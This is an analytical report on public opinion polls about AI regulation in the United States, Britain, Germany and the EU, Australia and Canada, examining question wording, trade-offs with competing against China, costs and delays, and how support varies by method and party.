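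Gallup's survey has the same limitation. It found that 80% wanted safety rules and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. In it, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The first two groups total 77%, close to Gallup's 79%. Since the 77% includes the 34% who answered "somewhat important", many people in such majorities may care only mildly about leading.

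In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten respondents said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. This suggests that more people would choose safety than competition with China if they had to pick one, but respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important.

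People also disagree about which country leads in AI. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. A question about giving up America's lead therefore makes little sense to many respondents. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might conclude that the United States has no lead to lose, or that any more delay would be too risky.

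### Questions that force a choice

Early survey questions that made people choose between caution and speed didn't ask them to accept falling behind China or give anything else up. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans, 75% of both parties preferred a careful approach, but that approach involved keeping dangerous tools away from foreign adversaries, so it would have appealed to people worried about China too. In another question, according to TIME, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over Beijing.

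The same problem affects a question that Fox News (2025) put to 1,001 registered voters that December. Asked what the top priority of American policy on AI development should be, 80% chose careful development to address risks within the United States, and 19% chose rapid advancement "to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". Fox News told voters that speed would help keep the lead, but not that being careful might lose it. Voters who expected careful American companies to stay ahead anyway could therefore choose care without believing they were giving up the lead.

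*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead in AI to China, and more Republicans wanted the rules than opposed them. Swartz doesn't give the percentages, so the size of the majority is unknown. In a March 2025 survey by the same company, most voters also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, although most supported keeping the country's lead too.

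Politico's polls suggest a much closer split between prioritizing safety and competing with China. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that in the spring, 54% of 2024 Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China developed faster. Trump voters who identify with MAGA were evenly divided, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to beat China with fewer safeguards.

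*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Politico asked respondents in September whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Respondents were split, even though 63% thought it was a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity. This is the best evidence that people don't always put safety first, but Politico asked about slowing down in general. A voter could reject a national slowdown and still accept a law that delayed each new model for a month of testing.

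| Poll | The cautious answer | Could the US lose ground? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the American advantage to enforce safety restrictions | Not mentioned | 50% to 23% in favour |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development | Not mentioned | 80% to 19% in favour |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Yes | A majority in favour |
| Politico, May 2026 (Trump voters only) | Safe and well-regulated AI | Yes | Non-MAGA: 54% in favour; MAGA: 42% to 42% |
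| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Shared international safety standards | Yes, in the opponents' argument | 55% to 26% in favour |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce a catastrophic risk | Yes | Split |

The 80% majority comes from a question that mentioned no downside to caution, and the results are closer in questions that mention falling behind. Differences between the pollsters, their samples and the proposals could explain some of that gap, and none of the published results includes a wording experiment that would isolate the effect of mentioning China. But a senator sponsoring a testing bill shouldn't count on 80% support if opponents convince voters that the bill would put China ahead.

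Mentioning competition with China may sway older voters the most. In the May Fox News poll, which didn't mention China in this question, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest before innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. In the December question, which did mention China, Balara reports that younger voters were the more cautious group. The questions differ in other ways, but this explanation fits Pew Research Center's results, where 56% of people aged 65 and over considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with only 26% of those under 30.

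Rivalry with China can also be a reason to support rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of likely voters, 71% said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage mattered more in AI policy than giving developers freedom to innovate, while 17% chose developers' freedom. Likely voters also supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries by 64% to 16%, even though critics warned that the limits could make American companies less competitive.

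Republicans especially favored those export limits, by 72% to 13%. They supported shared international safety standards by only 49% to 33%, after reading opponents' warning that China would continue "developing AI without restrictions". Export limits restrict China's access to American technology, while shared standards might restrict only the countries that sign them. Republicans may therefore be less worried about regulation itself than about regulation that China can ignore.

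### Higher prices, taxes and lost jobs

None of these polls included an estimate of how much a rule would cost respondents. The AI Policy Institute's questions mention "costly compliance requirements" for security rules and "costly legal disputes" over whistleblowers, and about 70% supported each proposal anyway. But AI companies would pay those costs, at least at first, and many voters might be happy with that. The Massachusetts survey specifies a $1 million fine, but companies would pay that too.

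Companies could pass some of the cost on to customers. If a developer spent an extra $20 million a year on tests, it could recover the money by charging ten million subscribers an extra $2 a year each. With only 500,000 subscribers, it would have to charge each of them $40. A voter who hears only that tests are "costly" can't tell which increase to expect.

Stating the cost in dollars could even increase support. An agency with an annual budget of $500 million would cost less than $4 per American household. Opponents may persuade more people by warning vaguely about bureaucracy than by citing that number.

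Pollsters have mostly asked about the costs of regulation that people seem to care about least. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of adults considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. About eight in ten considered protecting workers highly important, and a majority said the same about growing the economy.

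Prices may matter even more to voters. Fox News found that 90% of voters were extremely or very concerned about inflation, compared with 63% about AI. By May 2026, 58% called the cost of living the country's most important economic issue. These answers don't show that voters would give up safety tests to save money, but a poll that mentioned higher prices would challenge support for those tests much more than one that mentioned slower innovation.

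The California Chamber of Commerce's 2024 question on SB 1047 warned of lost jobs, but it was too one-sided in other ways to show how much that warning reduced support.

An argument about jobs could also backfire on opponents of regulation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. He would be unlikely to see slower progress as a threat to his job. In the spring Politico poll, 51% of non-MAGA Trump voters and 42% of MAGA Trump voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. A pollster testing how job losses affect support for a rule would have to specify which jobs the rule puts at risk, such as those at AI companies or on data center construction sites.

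Few questions mention that regulation could also make products less useful. The closest evidence is from Fathom's survey, where respondents split evenly between checking children's AI products before launch and releasing them faster with monitoring. Waiting longer for a particular product may bother people more than "slower innovation", which sounds like it affects someone else.

### How much slower?

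The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" gives no length for the delay, so one respondent may imagine two weeks and another five years. Both can support the standards, although the second has accepted a much longer delay. The range under discussion in Washington was fairly narrow, from the 30 days of early access in Trump's June order to the 90 in earlier drafts. The 86% in the Quinnipiac survey doesn't show whether people would prefer 30 days or 90, or would accept two years.

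A pollster could measure how support changes with the length of a delay by randomly assigning respondents to four groups. Everyone would read that a proposed law would require outside experts to test the most powerful AI models before release. One group would read nothing about delay, and each of the other three would read a different estimate of how long the tests would delay each new model: about one, six or 24 months. Respondents would then say whether they supported the law, opposed it or weren't sure.

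With 3,000 respondents, each group would have 750 people. If support were near 80%, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 750) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points.

A design effect of 1.5 from weighting would increase this to about five points. The survey could therefore detect a drop from 80% to 72%, but not one from 80% to 77%.

The results would also give a rough estimate of the longest delay a majority would accept. Suppose support was 80% with a one-month delay, 72% with six months and 48% with 24 months. If it fell steadily between the last two, it would reach 50% at about 22 months. A legislator could then tell that a 90-day review would be politically safe but a two-year review would not.

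Support might not fall at all, since most people want AI to slow down and some might like the law better with a longer delay. To make the delay a real drawback, the pollster could name something people would have to wait for, such as a model that helps doctors find cancers earlier. A random half of each group could also read that Chinese companies would release similar models during the delay. Comparing the halves would show how much mentioning the rivalry reduces support, which no existing poll can show.

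The same method works for costs. Different groups could read that the law would add $1, $5 or $20 a month to the price of an AI subscription or to a household's taxes. People tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical, so the drop in support from $1 to $20 would be more reliable than the level of support at any one price. The question should also describe what the money buys. Someone might pay $5 a month for tests that catch most dangerous models but not for tests that catch one in ten.

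## Support after hearing both sides or choosing between packages

Most poll questions give people at most one reason to oppose a rule. In a real debate, people would hear several reasons, the bill would combine several features, and its supporters would belong to a party. Three studies come closer to those conditions. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had people read a briefing and arguments from both sides, two Swedish political scientists had people choose between packages of rules, and the Institute for Family Studies assigned positions on AI to hypothetical candidates.

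### Ten arguments about testing

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), first describes AI's possible benefits, such as spotting tumours earlier, and what has gone wrong, such as biased decisions. It then explains that government can act after a product causes harm or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

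The main proposal covers AI programs that make decisions with large effects on people's lives, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance cover for a treatment. The government, or a third party it had verified, would test new programs for legal compliance, data security and unintended bias. Programs that failed could not go into general use, so the proposal is a form of release approval as well as a testing rule.

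Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each was. Experts on both sides of the debate had reviewed the text, according to the group's press release, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Argument | Side | Convincing | Very convincing |
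|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 84% | 40% |
| An AI program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | For | 84% | 47% |
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs | For | 83% | 39% |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | For | 82% | 45% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | For | 77% | 33% |
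| Officials could build their own bias into the tests | Against | 69% | 25% |
| Industry moves faster than government and already tests | Against | 64% | 22% |
| Existing law already holds companies liable | Against | 62% | 20% |
| Caution slows innovation and raises prices for consumers | Against | 60% | 20% |
| Companies lose business if they harm customers | Against | 59% | 19% |

After hearing both sides, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Since 69% found the argument about biased officials convincing, at least 48% of the sample must have found it convincing and still favoured the proposal (69 + 79 − 100). Many respondents apparently used "convincing" to mean that the other side had a point. Republicans were more receptive than Democrats to all five opposing arguments, yet a slightly larger share of them favoured the proposal (84% compared with 81%).

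This is a tougher test than most polls. One of the opposing arguments warned that companies would pass their costs on to consumers, a drawback that other pollsters rarely mention. But none of the five mentioned China, although the White House had just published a plan opposing regulation on the grounds that it would keep the United States from dominating AI. The supporting arguments were also more vivid, describing people who lost wages, homes and medical cover because of faulty software, while the opposing arguments were all general. A well-funded opponent would look for an equally vivid case, perhaps a patient who waited months for a useful program because it was held up in testing.

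### Audits and training data

In the same survey, 78% would let the government audit decision-making programs already in use, or hire third parties to do it, and make the companies fix any problems. This question came with no arguments of its own. People had just read ten arguments about testing, many of which also apply to audits, but not the objections specific to audits, such as the cost of repeated audits.

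After considering arguments on both sides, 74% favoured making companies tell the government, on request, what training data they had used and how they had obtained it. Before answering, 78% and 80% found the two arguments in favour convincing, and 59% and 66% found the two against convincing. The more convincing objection was that officials who suspect something illegal should have to persuade a judge first. The information would go to the government, so the 74% isn't evidence of support for making developers publish anything.

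None of these proposals is about frontier models. The briefing mentioned fears that highly autonomous systems could escape human control, but described them as long-term or hypothetical and focused on software that banks, insurers and employers already use. Support for frontier testing after a similar briefing could be higher because the possible harm is greater, or lower because fewer people can picture that harm.

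### Weaker support inside the 79%

Overall support was 79%, lower than in either party, because independents were less supportive. Among them, 63% favoured the tests and 37% opposed them. If the sample had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, independents made up a little under a fifth of it.

Independents were less convinced than both Republicans and Democrats by all five arguments for regulation, but they were no more convinced than Democrats by any of the arguments against it, so the opposing case doesn't seem to have persuaded them. They were also more likely to have read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI (46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats). A campaign on either side might therefore sway independents more than committed partisans.

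Some of the other support was lukewarm. Before the final question, people rated each proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". For the testing proposal, 70% gave a rating above 5, 15% gave exactly 5 and 15% gave less. In the final question, 79% favored the proposal, so at least nine percentage points of that support came from people who had rated it 5 or lower. That question offered only "favor" and "oppose", so respondents couldn't say they were unsure.

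| Proposal | In favour, 2024 | In favour, 2025 | Independents in favour, 2025 | Rated above "just tolerable", 2025 | In favour, February 2026, short question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 81% | 79% | 63% | 70% | 78% |
| Government audits | 77% | 78% | 65% | 70% | 74% |
| Training data disclosed to government | 72% | 74% | 61% | 65% | Not reported |

On the stricter measure, testing and audits still have a supermajority, but disclosure of training data falls just short of one.

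### Did the arguments change anyone's mind?

Support barely moved between March 2024 and the summer of 2025, though the two surveys are slightly different because the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters the first time and adults generally the second. Respondents read a briefing and arguments in both years, so the comparison can't show how the arguments affected support. Support of 79% after the arguments could have been a fall from 90% or a rise from 70%. Measuring the effect would have required a randomly chosen comparison group that saw no arguments.

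The February 2026 national survey in which 80% supported a new AI agency is a rough substitute. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that the survey also asked about testing and auditing decision-making programs. The questions were short. The version for states and congressional districts, printed in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), explains the purpose of both rules in one sentence and then asks people to choose "favor" or "oppose", with no briefing or arguments.

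Support for testing was 79% among people given ten arguments and 78% among people given none. For audits, it was 78% with the arguments and 74% without, a gap that chance could just about explain. The simplest reading is that balanced arguments changed few people's views, or changed similar numbers in each direction. But the surveys were six months apart and their wording also differed in other ways, which could hide an effect of several percentage points.

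The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used a more demanding method in October 2025, a Deliberative Poll, in which participants discuss proposals with each other and question experts instead of reading alone for 20 minutes. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll, which covered the proposals in Colorado's AI law and had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. It also had control groups, which the Maryland design lacked. But the groups were small, so chance alone could shift a single percentage by about seven points in the national group and 14 in the Colorado one, and only large changes of opinion would stand out. Colorado's law also concerned decision-making algorithms, so neither project tested deliberation about rules for frontier models.

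### Choosing between packages

A survey that asks about each feature of a law separately can find majorities for all of them without showing which ones people care about most. A conjoint experiment can, because people have to choose between whole packages. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents might see a pair of proposals like this:

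| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule would strengthen | People's safety | Innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Technology firms | Government |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

A woman who picks Proposal 1 might care about safety, trust firms more than officials, or dislike international rules, and it's impossible to tell which from her choice alone. But a computer sets each proposal's features at random, so across thousands of pairs, safety proposals are as likely as innovation proposals to come from governments and to apply nationally. If people choose 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, the 12-point gap must come from the purpose of the rule.

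Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to or took from a proposal's chance of being chosen.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
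| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 (could be chance) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 (could be chance) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 (could be chance) | −1.6 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 (could be chance) | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

For Americans, the purpose of a rule mattered about six times as much as who would develop it. The published estimates imply that they would choose a national safety rule developed by technology firms about 57% of the time, and a national innovation rule developed by the government about 43% of the time. The result doesn't fully support either side of the usual argument over self-regulation, because people did not strongly prefer government-written rules but favored firms' rules only when those rules were meant to protect people.

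These effects look small beside ordinary poll results, partly because of how the experiment works. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't decide the choice. Leaving those pairs out gives a figure closer to a normal forced choice:

16.8 / 0.57 ≈ 29 points, or roughly 65% for safety and 35% for innovation.

By the same calculation, Americans preferred government to firms by only about 52% to 48%. The margin was far wider, 62% to 24%, when the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between government-led and company-led standards. The wording and samples differ, but another reason for the gap may be that people asked only who should write the rules assume that companies would write them to suit themselves. The conjoint proposals stated the rules' purpose separately, which removes much of the reason to object to companies.

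The safety result, 65%, is also lower than the 80% to 19% split in the May 2026 Fox News question, which tied innovation to greater risks for the public. Lundgren and Tallberg described each purpose neutrally and introduced each topic with both benefits and risks, so their figure is probably the better guide to how Americans weigh the two goals before hearing what they would lose.

Careless answers may have shrunk all of these effects. The survey's strict attention check was an instruction, partway through a question about news sources, to tick only radio and TikTok. In the American sample, 44% failed it. People who click at random are equally likely to choose any feature, which pulls every difference towards zero. Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences when they kept only those who passed.

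Americans' indifference between national and international rules is consistent with the May Fox News poll, in which they split almost evenly on coordinating with other countries. It seems harder to reconcile with the 77% who told the Maryland group in February 2026 that they wanted a treaty on large-scale AI. But that question offered no national alternative, so people who would have been just as happy with an American law could say yes.

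Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. In the privileged group, the safety effect was 8.5 points smaller and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. Legislators who judge public opinion by the people they usually meet could therefore overestimate the demand for government control and underestimate the demand for safety.

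The study concludes that the American approach, which it describes as national self-regulation for the sake of innovation, is the combination least in line with what people want, and that package did come last in its results. The description fits federal policy in December 2025 reasonably well, but not the laws that California and New York had already passed. The experiment also doesn't show whether people want rules at all, because every proposal was a form of regulation. And "people's safety" could mean licences, audits or a published plan. A conjoint experiment on frontier models could vary those features, the length of any delay and the size of the fines, and show legislators which ones reduce support for a bill the most.

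### A candidate's position on AI

Voters who support a rule in a survey may not reward a politician for backing it. Toscano and Stone tried to measure whether they would, in the Institute for Family Studies survey that also asked about liability. They told each respondent about a candidate for Congress in their district, randomly a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centers. Respondents said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

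The results are net scores, the share who were more likely minus the share who were less likely. Liability helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own voters. The other two positions divided people more:

| Position | Democratic-leaning voters | Republican-leaning voters |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm to children | Favourable | Favourable |
| Limiting state AI laws | Unfavourable | Roughly neutral nationally; against in the states Trump won most easily |
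| Faster permits for data center power | Strongly unfavourable | Mixed; slightly against at most |

In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but in the states where he did worst, they favoured such candidates. This may be because Republicans in Tennessee or Louisiana trust their own legislatures to write AI laws, while those in California want Washington to restrain theirs. Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position is a winning one for any elected official, a broader claim than their finding about Republicans in Democratic states supports.

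Those regional differences are based on small groups. Splitting almost 6,200 people by the candidate's party, the position, the type of state and the respondent's own politics gives 36 groups averaging about 170 people. Chance could easily shift the net score of such a group by ten points. The finding of broad support for liability combines many of these groups, so it is much more reliable.

A larger problem is that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt". A Trump voter who says liability makes her more likely to support the Republican was probably going to support him anyway. A Harris voter can say the same about that Republican and still vote for the Democrat. Random assignment makes it fair to compare one position with another, but it doesn't show whether people would actually change their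 votes. The wording also matters, since the liability position mentioned children and the one on state laws offered no federal rules in return.

A more realistic version would use the conjoint method. Respondents would choose between two opposing candidates whose positions on AI, taxes, abortion and immigration were assigned at random. If a candidate's position on AI liability still affected people's choices when they also knew where both candidates stood on abortion, a senator would have good reason to think it could matter in a real race.

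## The same measures in other countries

Three British polls, by sponsors with different aims, each found that about four in five people support mandatory safety tests for AI. Two American polls on similar measures found support of 71% (AI Policy Institute) and 89% (Verasight), so the British results don't show that Britons and Americans disagree.

Ranking countries by their support for a measure requires polls with the same wording, answer choices and kind of sample in each country. The seven-country conjoint experiment came close to meeting these conditions, but most national polls don't. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, calls the field fragmented and AI "a varied and shifting concept". It is safer to compare how each country's public ranks the measures and whether people lean towards government, industry or international bodies.

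### Britain

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the Labour government had not proposed a bill to introduce them, and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. With no bill to describe, pollsters have asked about separate powers and duties.

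The best sample is in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024. When people could pick several things that would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% picked laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. This doesn't quite measure support, because someone who wants strict laws but would still feel uneasy about AI had no reason to pick them.

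On another question in that survey, closer to a specific measure, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators, not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. In Verasight's American survey, 80% would let federal officials block the release of a risky system. The British question was about importance and covered products already in use, so the eight-point difference doesn't show that Britons are stricter.

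Parker, who works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports a second survey of 1,928 adults in late 2025. Of these, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". At least 7% therefore agreed that products should wait for proof of safety but did not support mandatory tests. Some of them may have wanted a different kind of proof, but the statement may also have been easy to agree with.

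Agreement bias can't explain everything, because only 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI "even if this means lighter rules". But at least 27% agreed with both statements, so they wanted proof of safety before release but would accept lighter rules to stay competitive. This suggests that the British majority for caution could shrink in a debate about falling behind, as the American one seems to.

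The survey also found that 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes this as strong support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, which goes further than Parker's account. A person can think independent regulation is important and still prefer that an existing body do it.

*2025 Poll Results* (2025), from the campaign group ControlAI, describes the poll that covers the most measures at once, a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. Mandatory tests by the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and legal accountability for companies whose AI causes harm each had 82% support. Support was 76% for monitoring large computing clusters, 74% for making the institute a regulator and 71% for a licensing regime.

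ControlAI wants strict limits on advanced AI, which may have affected the question wording and the overall level of support. The ranking of the proposals is more informative, because the same people judged all of them. Support was 11 points lower for licences than for tests, similar to the nine-point drop in Verasight's survey from outside review to a power to block.

Of these five measures, testing by a government body had the most support in Britain, but it had the least support of the testing and review measures in the AI Policy Institute's American survey. The British question named a specialist institute, which respondents may have seen as more independent of politicians than the Trump administration's experts.

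Distrust of government is common in Britain too. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, reports that 85% wanted stronger government action on AI and 80% didn't trust the government to manage it, so at least 65% held both views. It also reports that 78% wanted the AI Security Institute or a similar body to have "real powers" to make AI systems safe, a phrase that could cover anything from inspecting models to banning them.

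The newest British result on testing comes from a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse material. *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that four in five adults wanted the government to ensure that AI is safe by design and to make companies test products for harms before release. The result is hard to apply to a frontier AI bill, because testing whether an image generator can produce abuse material would not show whether a model can help someone make bioweapons.

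### Germany and the European Union

The EU's broad AI law, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024, so the useful polling question there is whether officials should enforce it strictly and on time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to reduce the burden on companies and deal with problems in applying the act. Governments had been late in naming the responsible authorities, and the technical standards weren't ready (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed several key deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026).

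There seems to be little polling on that delay. The EU's 2026 Digital Decade survey focused on what keeps people from using AI, according to the European Commission's *92% of Europeans think protecting children online is a priority*. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that Europeans in the survey wanted a regulated approach to AI, but its figures are about independence from foreign technology, such as the 85% who wanted European-controlled digital infrastructure. A person could want that and still support giving companies another year to comply with the AI Act.

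The closest German question on enforcement is about social media. For *Einschätzungen zur Kontrolle und Regulierung von KI-generierten Inhalten* (2026), forsa surveyed 1,002 people on 5 and 6 May on behalf of the campaign group Campact. It found that 92% wanted stricter checks and penalties for large technology companies that don't delete AI-manipulated content, while 7% thought stricter checks unnecessary. The question named Meta, TikTok and Google, so people were judging platforms that host deepfakes rather than developers that skip safety tests.

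The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* describes a forsa survey of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, a technical inspection and certification organisation. Because most respondents had not heard of the Act, a poll about it would first have to explain it. The survey also found that 68% had little or no confidence in government policy to limit the harm from AI.

The EU's AI Act doesn't seem to have reassured Germans. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that the share of Germans who considered the rules on AI adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, although the Act came into force in between. In the United States, which had no comparable federal law, a third or less also thought the rules adequate. These answers may reflect worry about AI more than knowledge of the law, since 83% of people across the study's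 47 countries knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country.

An older German survey helps explain why people support legal requirements. The polling company forsa interviewed 1,506 people by phone for the federal government from 26 to 28 June 2023, more than a year before the AI Act took effect. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) fitted a Bayesian network to the answers. This statistical model maps which answers depend on which others, so researchers can fix one answer and calculate how likely the rest become.

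Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's proposed rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Awareness of the rules depended mainly on how interested people were in AI and whether they looked for information. Support for legal requirements and opinions of the EU's proposal are linked partly because the questions overlap. Someone who thinks the proposed rules are too weak will almost certainly want some rules.

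To measure how much a predictor matters, Cremaschi and colleagues calculated the share of the variance in people's answers that it accounts for. Even a strong predictor can account for little when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 98% of those who find the rules too weak want legal requirements, compared with 82% of everyone else, and the two groups are the same size. Overall support is then 90%, and the predictor accounts for

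0.08² / (0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.07, or 7% of the variance.

A campaign that changed what Germans think of the AI Act might therefore barely move overall support for having a law.

### Australia

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes the Australian survey that covers measures closest to those in American frontier AI laws. In this University of Queensland survey of 933 people, nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory safety tests, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust in AI. Support for the laws themselves may be lower, because a person who opposes mandatory audits as too expensive could still trust an audited model more.

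The survey also specified a length of delay, unlike the American questions on slower progress. Noetel reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Respondents had to assume that both risk figures were correct. A safety test that delays one model by three months doesn't guarantee such a reduction, so the result doesn't show how long a review Australians would tolerate.

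A second survey shows how much a middle option can change the result. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 adults online from 20 to 28 January 2026. Asked how Australia should regulate AI, 36% chose strict rules that limit risk even if they slow innovation, 53% chose a "balanced approach" and 5% chose minimal rules. When the pollster asked the balanced group which way they leaned, 69% of all respondents chose or leaned towards strict rules and 22% chose or leaned towards minimal ones.

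About six in ten of the balanced group must have leaned towards strict rules and about a third towards minimal ones. The campaign could truthfully report that Australians prefer strict rules by three to one, and an industry group could report that only about a third chose them when offered a middle option. Support for strict rules has risen on both questions since August 2025, from 28% to 36% on the first and from 64% to 69% on the second.

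Only 9% of Australians had heard of their government's new AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. After reading a description of the institute, 57% thought its approach would be effective, 24% thought it would be ineffective and 18% were unsure. Americans who say they want an AI agency are rarely asked whether it would be effective. But the Australian institute was meant to advise and support regulators, so the 57% is weak evidence about confidence in a body that could fine companies or block models.

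### Canada

Canadians want strong AI regulation but doubt that anyone can deliver it. *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (Angus Reid Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the non-profit institute's online panel from 7 to 11 May. The methodology note gives a sample of 1,803 adults, while the charts give 1,680. Among respondents, 68% said Canadian governments must "heavily regulate" AI and technology companies even if this slows development, 16% would let companies regulate themselves, and 16% were unsure.

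In the same survey, 74% thought no government was equipped to regulate AI fast enough to keep up with it. At least 42% of respondents must have held this view and still wanted heavy regulation. They may think slow rules are better than none, or want a simpler law that doesn't need constant updates.

The party gap in Canada was much wider than in most American polls on testing. Among Liberal voters, 84% supported heavy regulation, compared with 52% of Conservatives, a gap of 32 points. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by only eight points on required federal review. One explanation is that Canada's Conservatives, unlike Republicans in Washington, were out of power. The word "heavily" may also have put off Conservatives who would accept a narrower rule.

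Canadian polls on liability and regulators have concentrated on children. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies* reports answers from 1,306 people about Bill C-34, which covers social media and chatbots. It found that 82% supported stronger legal liability for platforms and 72% supported an independent regulator with the power to fine. The results are also some evidence on AI, since 83% wanted the same or similar rules for AI chatbots, but respondents gave the first two answers with social media in mind.

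| Survey | Measures in order of support |
|---|---|
| ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Government testing 82%, company accountability 82%, institute as regulator 74%, licences 71% |
| Parker, Britain, late 2025 | Power to halt the use of harmful tools 89%, power to remove them from public access 85%, mandatory testing 82% |
| Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Canada | Age-appropriate design codes 84%, liability 82%, regulator with the power to fine 72% |

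In both Britain and Canada, holding companies accountable for harm was more popular than creating a regulator. In American surveys, support falls when a measure lets officials block a model. In the second British survey, however, the power to halt harmful tools was more popular than testing, probably because the question described tools already found to cause harm, whereas officials who block a release must act on a prediction of harm.

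### Government, industry or international bodies

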